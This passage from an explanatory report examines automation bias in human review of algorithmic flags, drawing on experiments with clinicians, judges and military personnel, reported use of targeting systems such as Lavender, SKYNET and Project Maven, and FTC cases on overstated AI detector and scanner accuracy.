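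Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the source was well tested and 4.6% when it wasn't, while testing made little difference to how often the public switched.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias, but this figure is probably much too high. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 1,560 rounds with AI advice in total. The analysis covers 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, participants who were right from the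 start and kept their answer after receiving correct advice would count as having rejected that advice.

The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is better supported, but their training may not be the cause. The cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the public did, and West Point selects its students. Horowitz told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military. The test also gave participants no chance to make errors of omission.

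The largest experiment on serving personnel suggests an aversion to AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a replica of a real military targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). One of the researchers, Shereshevsky (2026), writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The difference was greatest when many civilians might be harmed. It disappeared when participants were given more detailed information, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

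This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically trust a machine more than a colleague, but it doesn't show that they catch the machine's mistakes. If reviewers approved 70% of wrong recommendations from a person and 60% from a machine, they would show an aversion to the machine and still approve most of its errors. An explanation that makes people more willing to approve strikes is an improvement only if it makes them more willing to approve the right ones.

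All these experiments assign conditions at random, so they can isolate the effect of a label or an explanation on an individual decision, but they can't reproduce months of repetitive work or a commander who wants a certain number of targets by evening. The seven-second limit in the aircraft test is a different kind of pressure from a daily quota, and a short survey can't easily imitate the conditions described in accounts of targets approved after 20-second checks. Real consequences might also make people more careful than they are in a survey. Kahn and colleagues add that if an army's procedures tell staff to trust a system more than it deserves, the fault lies with the organisation, and a test of individual bias would not detect it.

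Realistic simulations come closer to actual work. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a project that recorded participants' choices in simulated operations instead of asking them what they would do. The project's findings suggest that people sometimes completely disregard a decision-support tool's data, in which case the tool's accuracy doesn't affect their decisions.

### Clinicians who see a wrong prediction

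Medical experiments provide clearer evidence of automation bias because some measure how well people do without the machine. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 American clinicians descriptions of real patients admitted to hospital with breathing failure. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They judged some patients without AI. For others, one group saw all the AI's predictions, while another saw the correct ones, with each wrong one replaced by a message saying that the decision was left to them.

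The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions led clinicians to treat more of the patients who didn't need treatment and miss more of those who did. Hiding those predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians still missed more of the patients who needed treatment than they did without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the disease, although they had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean that. An investigator could similarly mistake the absence of a flag on a benefit claim for a sign that the claim is honest.

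Missed treatments increased by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software, but by only two among those who had. The group that had used it also included more physicians and more older clinicians, so familiarity with the software may not explain the difference.

Deference was much stronger in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

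| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. These figures don't show how the readers would have done without a suggestion, so part of the drop may come from readers who would have scored below 80% alone. Real products may also be wrong less often than 12 times in 40.

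Warning reviewers that a system is unreliable does not necessarily stop them from following its wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians did so even after such a warning.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* contrasts its own small study with one of 223 dermatologists who made little use of AI advice. The participants in the small study, mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations even though they reported lower trust in them. An agency that surveys its reviewers about their trust in a system may therefore learn little about how often they follow its mistakes.

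### Judges, caseworkers and admissions officers

Judges often depart from risk scores. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research and finds no sign that judges rely on the scores too much. In the first randomised trial in a real court, decisions matched the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations 70% of the time, but judges would have reached many of those decisions without it. Showing judges the assessment made no significant difference to the rate of either kind of error.

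The trial covered 1,891 cases, but Raji and Liu (2025) note in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that only one judge took part. The judge saw the assessment only in even-numbered cases. They point out that someone who sees a score in only half the cases may ignore it to stay consistent, or may start applying its logic to the other half. Either would shrink the measured effect, so a court that used scores in every case might get a different result.

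Overriding a score helps only if the judge knows something useful that the score leaves out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. Those judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict whether a defendant would misbehave. Both groups overrode the algorithm, so a court can't judge the quality of its overrides by counting them.

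Overrides can also be unfair. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode a recommended default in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. But the paper also describes a child welfare hotline where staff were less likely to follow a risk score when it had been miscalculated, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

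Lee and colleagues ran an experiment with admissions officers at a selective American university. Two models with similar overall accuracy scored 19,545 applications from 1 to 10, and gave different scores to 73% of applicants. For each application, the officers saw the score from one randomly chosen model. Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

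The officers had essays and recommendation letters to read, and no rule tied their decision to the score. The result suggests that people with plenty of other evidence can avoid being swayed by an arbitrary number. But the true increase could plausibly be as high as about one percentage point, which is substantial when only about 4% of these applicants got in. The result also doesn't show that officers caught errors, because there was no agreed right answer about whom to admit.

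People who monitor a machine without expertise or extra information may correct the wrong outputs. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 online participants a prediction task and a choice between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and seven percentage points more often if they could adjust its recommendations. But they were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate. According to an earlier version of the paper, participants' adjustments made the final decisions worse.

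### Why reviewers check less carefully

When true cases are rare, reviewers become used to rejecting flags. In the running example, at a base rate of 0.1%, about one flag in 56 is correct. A reviewer who has just rejected 50 flags has good reason to expect the next one to be wrong, and may dismiss a true case that doesn't stand out. The experiments described here did not directly vary how rare true cases were, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

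When errors are rare, reviewers may instead stop looking for them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving a system can therefore lead reviewers to catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a system produces 1,000 wrong flags and reviewers catch 79% of them, leaving 210. If an upgrade cuts the wrong flags to 300 but reviewers trust the system more and catch only 30%, 210 still remain.

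Workload limits how carefully reviewers can check flags. If it takes ten minutes to check a flag properly, the 5,850 flags in the running example need 975 hours. An agency that provides only 195 hours allows two minutes per flag, even if it officially requires careful review. Raji and Liu model a judge who becomes less responsive as the share of "high risk" predictions rises, because the judge can act on only a limited number of people. In their model, lowering a system's threshold changes how the judge treats every flag, including those the system would have raised at the old threshold.

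Repeated false alarms have a similar effect, often called alert fatigue. Raji and Liu cite research on sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in which a few bad predictions were enough to cause alert fatigue among clinicians. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found cases in which trust collapsed after people saw a system make mistakes, even though the system was performing as well as expected. A reviewer who knows in advance that five flags in six will be wrong has less reason to lose trust after the first few false alarms.

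Expected blame may also affect a reviewer's decision. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. What counts as inaction depends on how the agency designs the process. If a benefit stops automatically unless the reviewer objects, accepting a wrong flag is the passive choice, and the reviewer may expect less blame for it. If the benefit continues until the reviewer signs an order to stop it, rejecting the flag is the passive choice. Managers can give reviewers another reason to agree with the system by asking for a written explanation only when they disagree. Requiring one for both decisions would take more time but would remove that incentive.

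### When review helps

The best reviewers in these studies had relevant information that the system lacked and enough time to use it. For example, a judge may know the circumstances of an offence, and an admissions officer can read an essay. Sele and Chugunova say the value of review depends on the system's reliability, the reviewer's expertise and whether the reviewer can see and understand the data behind a recommendation. A reviewer without extra information can still help by noticing different things in the same data, as people do with faces.

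Flags are also easier to review when the reviewer can check them against a fact, as Roseville's dispatchers could with photographs of licence plates. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify.

Explanations are a less dependable remedy. They reduced aversion among the Israeli personnel, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation that points to a document the reviewer can open is probably more useful than one that only lists the factors behind a score, because the reviewer can check the explanation against the document.

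Reviewers also need the authority to reject a flag, and the agency has to be willing to miss some true cases. If the agency would not accept missing a third of them, it should give reviewers more time or better evidence instead of telling them to approve more flags. In the table of three equally able reviewers, the trusting one finds 207 more true cases than the middle one but approves action against nearly 1,500 more innocent people.

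### Measuring the quality of review

Overall accuracy is as misleading a measure of reviewers as it is of systems. In the running example, the reviewer who rejects 79% of wrong flags and confirms 67% of correct ones makes the right decision on 77% of flags. A reviewer who rejected every flag without looking would be right on 85% of them. An agency should therefore measure separately the share of wrong flags its reviewers reject and the share of correct flags they confirm.

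One way to test reviewers is to give them cases whose answers the agency already knows. The agency mixes some wrong flags and some correct ones into the normal queue without telling reviewers which they are, and removes them before anyone acts on them. If reviewers reject 79 of 100 wrong flags planted this way, the true rate at which they catch wrong flags is probably between about 70% and 86%. The correct flags are essential because without them a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

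The seeded errors should be mistakes the system has made. Invented errors may be too easy to catch, as the difference between the loosest and strictest bands in the face recognition study suggests. Seeded errors can also train reviewers. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends practising on simulated cases with deliberately wrong AI recommendations, and making an independent assessment first.

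An easier check is to compare the override rate, the share of flags that reviewers reject, with the share known to be wrong. In the running example, 84.6% of flags are wrong. If reviewers rejected only 5% of flags, they must have accepted at least 94% of the wrong ones, even if every rejection was right. A low override rate can therefore reveal rubber-stamping. A rate close to 84.6% wouldn't prove that review is good, because reviewers who rejected that share of flags at random would also reject about 84.6% of the correct ones.

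In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) report two experiments in which people judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system. Wrong support harmed people's judgements more when they received it before making their own judgement than when they received it afterwards. Recording a reviewer's judgement before and after showing the score also lets an agency count how often the score turned a right answer into a wrong one and how often it did the reverse.

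Reviewing cases without the system's help takes longer, so an agency with many flags might do it for a random sample. It works only if the reviewer doesn't know that the system flagged the case, and a reviewer who receives only flagged claims does know. Mixing in unflagged claims solves this, as the UK's Department for Work and Pensions does when it tests its model for benefit advances. It also gives reviewers a chance to find cases the system missed.

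Someone also has to follow up a random sample of the flags that reviewers reject. If an agency investigates only the flags its reviewers confirm, it will find the innocent people they wrongly confirmed but not the true cases they dismissed. A reviewer who became more sceptical would then appear to improve, because a larger share of the confirmed flags would be correct.

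## Military targeting and the 90 per cent figure

In late October 2023, according to Israeli intelligence officers, the Israeli army checked a random sample of several hundred people whom a system called Lavender had marked as militants. It found that 90% of these flags were correct, and then let officers act on the system's other flags with almost no checking. Random sampling is a sensible way to measure the quality of flags, but the army reportedly used the result to decide how carefully its officers would look at tens of thousands of other people, and a flag could lead the air force to bomb someone's home.

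### The reported use of Lavender

These claims come from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published with its Israeli sister site, Local Call. The investigation is based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers who said they had worked with AI targeting tools during the war in Gaza.

By their account, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. Its developers had trained it on data about known members, so people who resembled them scored highly. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, suggests signs such a system could use, including frequent changes of phone or address and membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Anyone who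 scored above a threshold was listed as a potential target, and at its longest the list contained 37,000 people.

In earlier wars, the army bombed only senior militants in their homes, after officers had cross-checked the evidence on each one. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the army made every member of the group's military wing a target. About two weeks into the war, it checked the random sample and gave general approval to use Lavender's lists. Officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence or ask why Lavender had marked someone. One officer, whom the article calls B., described spending about 20 seconds on each person, just long enough to confirm that the target was a man. B. checked this because the army knew of no women in either military wing.

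That check could not protect a man whom Lavender had mistaken for a militant. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name. According to B., most mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to someone else, such as a son or brother.

Other software alerted officers when a flagged man entered his family's home, and the air force then bombed the home. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

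### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military denies that it used Lavender in this way. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), a statement last updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. An analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and a commander then decides on each strike after considering the expected harm to civilians. Analysts may not rely on the tools alone, "regardless of how accurate they are". Under these rules, even a reliable 90% figure would not have justified the reported approval.

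The statement confirms that Lavender exists and that analysts use it to find information about suspected militants. It doesn't give an error rate, the number of people Lavender covered, or the time analysts spent on each. Those figures come from unnamed officers. Four of them gave the figure of 37,000 people, while the 20 seconds per person comes from one officer's account of their own work. The officers' accounts conflict on timing. One officer said the army stopped bombing junior militants on a large scale after a week or two, but the general approval reportedly came about two weeks in.

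The military and the officers could both be partly right. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) suggests that the military describes how the tools and procedures should work, while the officers describe what happened under pressure. Elliott notes that the air force reported striking 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty to review them. That would give each lawyer about 17 minutes per target, which is very little for such a decision but far more than 20 seconds. Those strikes took place before the reported approval of Lavender's lists, so they are evidence of general haste, not of how officers used Lavender.

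Cox, a former military lawyer, replied to Elliott that lawyers don't have to review every target and that scholars should treat anonymous testimony with great caution. However, the Jerusalem Post describes a report that senior Israeli officers debated whether AI recommendations had received enough scrutiny.

### What the 90% measures

The army took its sample from people Lavender had already marked, so the 90 per cent that +972 Magazine calls accuracy is a positive predictive value (PPV). If it held for the whole list, 33,300 of the 37,000 people were correctly marked and 3,700 were not.

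The other measures depend on how many militants there were in Gaza. The IDF says only that Hamas has tens of thousands, so the table uses an assumed figure of 40,000 among 2.3 million residents.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 33,300 ÷ 37,000 | 90% |
| Accuracy | 2,289,600 ÷ 2,300,000 | 99.5% |
| False positive rate | 3,700 ÷ 2,260,000 | 0.16% |
| Sensitivity | 33,300 ÷ 40,000 | 83% |

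On these numbers, Lavender mistakenly marked 3,700 people for possible killing, but a spokesperson could truthfully describe the same mistakes as an error rate of less than 0.2% among people who were not militants.

Lavender's sensitivity, the share of militants it marked, is a guess because the officers described no check of the people it had not marked. If there were 60,000 militants, Lavender marked only 56% of them.

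A PPV of 90% would be remarkable. When only 1.7% of a population are militants, nine in ten flags can be correct only if the system flags militants at about 500 times the rate it flags everyone else. It therefore matters how the checkers decided who was a militant. If they looked at the same phone records as Lavender, they could easily have missed cases where a militant had given his phone to his brother.

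The article is also unclear about what the checkers were looking for. At one point it says they tested for affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere it treats the remaining 10% as people outside the military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so many people worked for it without fighting. The IDF's rules allow attacks on members of an armed group and on people taking a direct part in hostilities. If one in ten of those the checkers confirmed had only a civilian job in the Hamas government, about 81% of the people on the list would have been lawful targets.

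Identifying a militant correctly does not by itself make a strike lawful. The attacker must also consider whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose an air force bombs the homes of 100 marked people, ten of them wrongly identified, and each strike kills the marked person and ten bystanders. The strikes kill 1,010 civilians: 1,000 bystanders and the ten misidentified people. With perfect identification, the air force would have carried out only 90 of the strikes, but these would still have killed 900 bystanders.

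### From several hundred people to 37,000

The article doesn't give the exact sample size. If it was 300, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300), or about 3.4 percentage points. The share of wrong flags would then be between 6.6% and 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 of the 37,000 people.

That range allows only for chance and assumes the checkers made no mistakes. If they confirmed three in ten of the incorrect flags and rejected no correct ones, the true share of incorrect flags would be about 14%, or 5,300 people.

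The calculation also assumes that the army took the sample from the list of 37,000. The officers said the length of the list kept changing, and B. said that on days when they ran short of targets, they attacked people with lower scores. A sample taken at one threshold provides little information about the people added at a lower one. Suppose the army had checked a list of 20,000 people, found 90% of them correctly marked, and then lowered the threshold to add 17,000 more, of whom 60% were militants. The PPV of the longer list would be 76%, and 8,800 people on it would be wrongly marked.

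A change in the definition of a militant can be harder to notice, because it may raise the measured PPV. B. said that when the army defined Hamas operatives more broadly, Lavender marked many police officers and civil defence workers. If the checkers also used the broader definition, they would count these flags as correct. Another officer said that Lavender's training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, which could have led the system to associate civilian patterns of phone use with militants.

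The army would therefore have needed a new sample whenever it changed the threshold or the definition. It would also have needed one as the data aged, because people in a war zone often change phones and homes.

### Phone records in Pakistan

Even a very low false positive rate can wrongly flag many people when software screens a whole country, as an earlier system shows. In 2015, The Intercept published US National Security Agency (NSA) slides about a project called SKYNET. The agency wanted to find couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders by analysing how people in Pakistan used their mobile phones and where they travelled. It scanned about 55 million phones.

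The agency knew of only seven couriers' phones. It trained the software on six of them, tested whether it could find the seventh, and repeated this with a different phone left out each time. It measured false positives on 100,000 randomly chosen phones, which it assumed did not belong to couriers. In a second version, it also trained the software on phone numbers from intelligence reports that mentioned couriers. The table applies the published error rates to all 55 million phones. The number of real couriers is unknown, so the PPV is based on an assumed 1,000.

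| | Known couriers only | With numbers from reports |
|---|---|---|
| Couriers missed | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 0.18% | 0.008% |
| Phones wrongly flagged | 99,000 | 4,400 |
| PPV with 1,000 couriers | 0.5% | 10% |

In *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, Grothoff and Porup (2016) estimate that 15,000 people would be wrongly flagged at the lower rate. They applied that rate to Pakistan's whole population, but the agency scanned only 55 million phones, so 4,400 is the better estimate.

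Even that estimate is uncertain, because 0.008% is only about eight phones in the sample of 100,000. The true total for 55 million phones could be anywhere between about 1,900 and 8,700 by chance alone. The miss rate is much less certain, since it comes from seven phones. Grothoff and Porup also point out that the seven couriers belonged to a known group, so each was probably easier to find using the other six than an unknown courier would be.

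The slides describe the second version as 46 times better than random selection. Of the 100 highest-scoring phones, six were already under surveillance, compared with an expected 0.13 in a random 100. Some of the other 94 may have belonged to couriers nobody had found yet. But according to Grothoff and Porup, the highest-scoring phone probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose trips to interview militants gave him a travel pattern like a courier's.

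Nobody has shown that the agency's flags led directly to drone strikes. Strikes in Pakistan killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people from 2004 to early 2016, so the United States did not kill everyone the first version would have flagged. A security researcher told SC Magazine that the software was more likely advisory, with analysts making the final decisions, but this was the researcher's expectation, not inside knowledge.

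The software could have been far more reliable if the agency had screened only people with links to known suspects. George Danezis, a computer scientist whom Grothoff and Porup quote, notes that the base rate is much higher in this group. Among 10,000 such people, 500 of them couriers, the software would have flagged 250 couriers and, at a 0.18% false positive rate, about 17 other people, a PPV of 94%. In practice the false positive rate would probably be higher, because a courier's friends and relatives are likely to travel and use their phones in similar ways.

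### Project Maven in Somalia and Syria

Lavender and SKYNET scored people using data about them. Project Maven, an American military programme, uses AI mainly to detect vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage and satellite images. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) investigated Maven's early use. The investigation was for The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties.

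Shabibi compared American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with those in the two years after. The first three rows of figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises the investigation, and the last row is calculated from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
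| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mainly because the number of strikes more than doubled. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. With so few strikes, the increase from one in seven to one in five could easily be due to chance.

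American policy also changed around the same time. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. According to The Intercept (2019), this lifted a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) says reported strikes then rose sharply. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The looser rules covered the whole period after Maven arrived but only the last nine months of the period before.

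It would be better to compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, but the military keeps the information needed to do so secret. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reply to people who say it did, but the figures are equally poor evidence that Maven made things worse.

Shabibi also describes a case from Syria. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

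If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat the people in it as a threat. A test of vehicle detection would count the case as a success.

Published comparisons with human analysts are rare. In one set of tests, analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified objects 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. These percentages don't show how often either reported a target that wasn't there, or how well they would have done together.

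Maven's performance also varied greatly from place to place. Most of the published figures come from Katrina Manson's book about the project. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, reports that models' success rates fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than they had against dusty ground. According to Bot Mutiny, the first models detected fewer than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes fewer than 10%. Later models may be much better, but an army still has to test them where it plans to use them.

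Maven now supports far larger operations. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war, about 340 a day. Maven combined data on enemy positions. The White House said every one was a legitimate military target, which would mean a positive predictive value (PPV) of 100%. News organisations reported the destruction of civilian facilities, and critics blamed too much reliance on AI. Manson told Tech Policy Press that AI was not necessarily the reason for the pace of the strikes.

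### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its target is military. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks this duty is probably also part of customary law. Customary law binds even states that have not joined the treaty, such as Israel and the United States.

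Wolf argues that the duty applies at every stage where a mistake could lead to an attack on a civilian. Otherwise, carelessness at one stage would undo the careful work done at the stage before. The table lists Wolf's stages, with examples based on the reports about Lavender.

| Stage | Possible mistake | Possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which groups are lawful targets | Including civil defence workers | Check the legal status of each group |
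| Choosing a method | Using software that makes more false flags than people do | Use the slower method |
| Choosing the signs and the threshold | Treating frequent changes of phone as strong evidence | Measure the share of wrong flags, then change the signs or raise the threshold |
| Classifying each person | Accepting a flag on a militant's brother | Give a reviewer time and information the software lacks |
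| Identifying and locating the target | Tracking a phone that someone else now carries | Confirm who has the phone |

Errors at different stages compound. If 90% of marked people are militants, tracking software correctly locates 90% of the people it follows, and the two kinds of error are independent, then 81% of strikes will be aimed at a militant who is there. The officers who described Lavender said the air force sometimes bombed a house when the target was not inside.

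Many of the difficulties come from using indirect signs. A soldier who sees someone carrying ammunition for an armed group sees directly what makes that person a target. Software like Lavender instead uses signs that tend to go with membership, such as contact with known militants. Wolf accepts that several weak signs can together be strong evidence, as a uniform usually is in a war between states. But not every militant will show all of them. In one of Wolf's examples, 99% of people who show every sign are militants, but half of all militants lack at least one sign. An army that wants to find more militants has to lower the threshold, and will then wrongly flag more civilians.

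The law requires only feasible precautions. Wolf interprets this as weighing the civilian lives a precaution would save against its military disadvantages, such as delay or missed targets. On this reading, the law is more likely to require halving the share of wrong flags when that share is 20% than when it is 1%. Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At an hour each, 100 analysts working ten hours a day would need just over five weeks. That is a substantial burden in a war, though an army could reduce it by striking fewer people.

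By the rule for setting a lender's threshold, striking someone who has a 90% chance of being a militant makes sense only if killing a civilian by mistake is at most nine times as bad as sparing a militant. The 90% figure was an average, so people who scored just above Lavender's threshold were probably less than 90% likely to be militants.

Wolf says an army should first measure how often a system's flags are wrong, then combine that rate with how often reviewers catch the mistakes. According to the officers, the Israeli army did measure how often its flags were wrong, but used the result to justify weaker review.

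Anyone who sets a legal limit on such errors would also have to define them precisely. Wolf first describes the false positive rate as the share of civilians wrongly classified as targets, but some later examples use the share of flags that are wrong. For Lavender, the first would be about 0.16% and the second 10%. A 1% limit would therefore permit the system under the first definition and forbid it under the second.

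### The case that such tools could protect civilians

An analyst who has to search huge amounts of intelligence by hand may overlook evidence that a suspect is a civilian. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that armies use AI to sort such data partly to avoid mistakes caused by fatigue. The IDF says its tools give analysts more up-to-date information and so reduce errors. Cox, the former military lawyer, argues that better targeting can reduce harm to civilians. Wolf sees no inherent reason why a system that uses AI should wrongly flag more people than human analysts do.

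People's judgement can also be poor in wartime. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and said that everyone in the unit had lost someone on 7 October. This is a serious argument for using software to challenge an angry officer's decision, but a much weaker one for letting software add people to a list that the same officers then approve in seconds.

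All these benefits depend on data quality. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations.

More precise targeting can also lead to more civilian deaths if it allows many more strikes. An army that carries out 100 strikes and wrongly identifies 20% of its targets makes 20 mistakes. If software cuts that share to 5% but enables the army to carry out 1,000 strikes, the army makes 50 mistakes. Military commanders might reply that the extra strikes shorten the war and save lives overall. To test that, researchers would need to know how many civilians the army killed with the software and what the army would have done without it.

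Governments could provide some of this evidence by recording which strikes used AI and publishing their findings on civilian harm. But DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that the US military's Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm for Somalia in 2025.

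## The argument from accuracy to delegation

The officers who described Lavender said that one sample check persuaded the Israeli army to let its flags stand almost unexamined. Civilian organisations can reason in a similar way. They measure a system's accuracy, like the result, and delegate, which means letting the output settle, or nearly settle, what happens to a person. A careful version of this argument has four premises:

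1. The system will be as accurate in use as it was in testing.
2. It makes fewer mistakes than the people or process it would replace.
3. Its mistakes are no worse in kind than theirs.
4. A person will catch the mistakes that matter.

If all four premises are true, an organisation that refuses to delegate will wrongly jail, accuse or turn away more people than it would if it delegated. That is a strong reason to delegate, and anyone who opposes delegation should be able to say which premise is false or why making fewer mistakes is not enough.

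### Whether the tested figure holds in use

A test result may not hold in real use because the test cases were easier than real ones, the mix of people differs, the operator changes the threshold, or people adapt to the system. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against misleading advertising, has brought several cases that illustrate this. The companies settled, so no court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

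Workado, an Arizona company, advertised that its detector could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98.3% accuracy. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% came from a test on academic writing. Workado sold the detector mainly for marketing copy and other everyday text but never tested it on such material. When the students tested the model on non-academic text, their best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

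The 53.2% is a sensitivity, the share of AI-written text that the detector caught. The FTC called it an accuracy rate when it announced the case, and an official said the product did "no better than a coin toss". The detector was far worse than advertised, but it did much better than a coin, which would also flag half of all human writing. If the students tested equal numbers of human and AI texts, and the 53.2% and 74.5% come from the same test, the detector correctly passed 95.8% of human writing, because 74.5% is the average of 53.2% and 95.8%.

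On the same assumptions, the detector's accuracy would be 92% if a tenth of the texts were AI-written and 57% if nine tenths were.

Workado's product also helped people avoid detection by highlighting suspicious sentences in red and suggesting rewrites. One advertisement promised to turn AI text into "undetectable AI content". Suppose a detector catches 90 of every 100 AI-written texts, and half the writers it catches revise their text until it passes. The detector then catches only 45. It still flags as many human writers as before, so a larger share of its flags are wrong.

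Operators may change the threshold after a serious failure, and any error rates measured at the old setting then no longer apply. Evolv sold AI weapon scanners to more than 800 American schools, and the FTC alleged that the company falsely claimed they would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. In October 2022, a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that a scanner had reportedly missed. School officials then made the system more sensitive, which led to a false alarm rate of 50%.

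It is unclear whether the 50% is a share of alarms or of people scanned, and the difference can be very large. The EFF, an American digital rights group, reports that in a trial in the New York subway, Evolv's scanners gave 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans and found 12 knives and no guns. False alarms were therefore 4.3% of scans but 91% of alarms.

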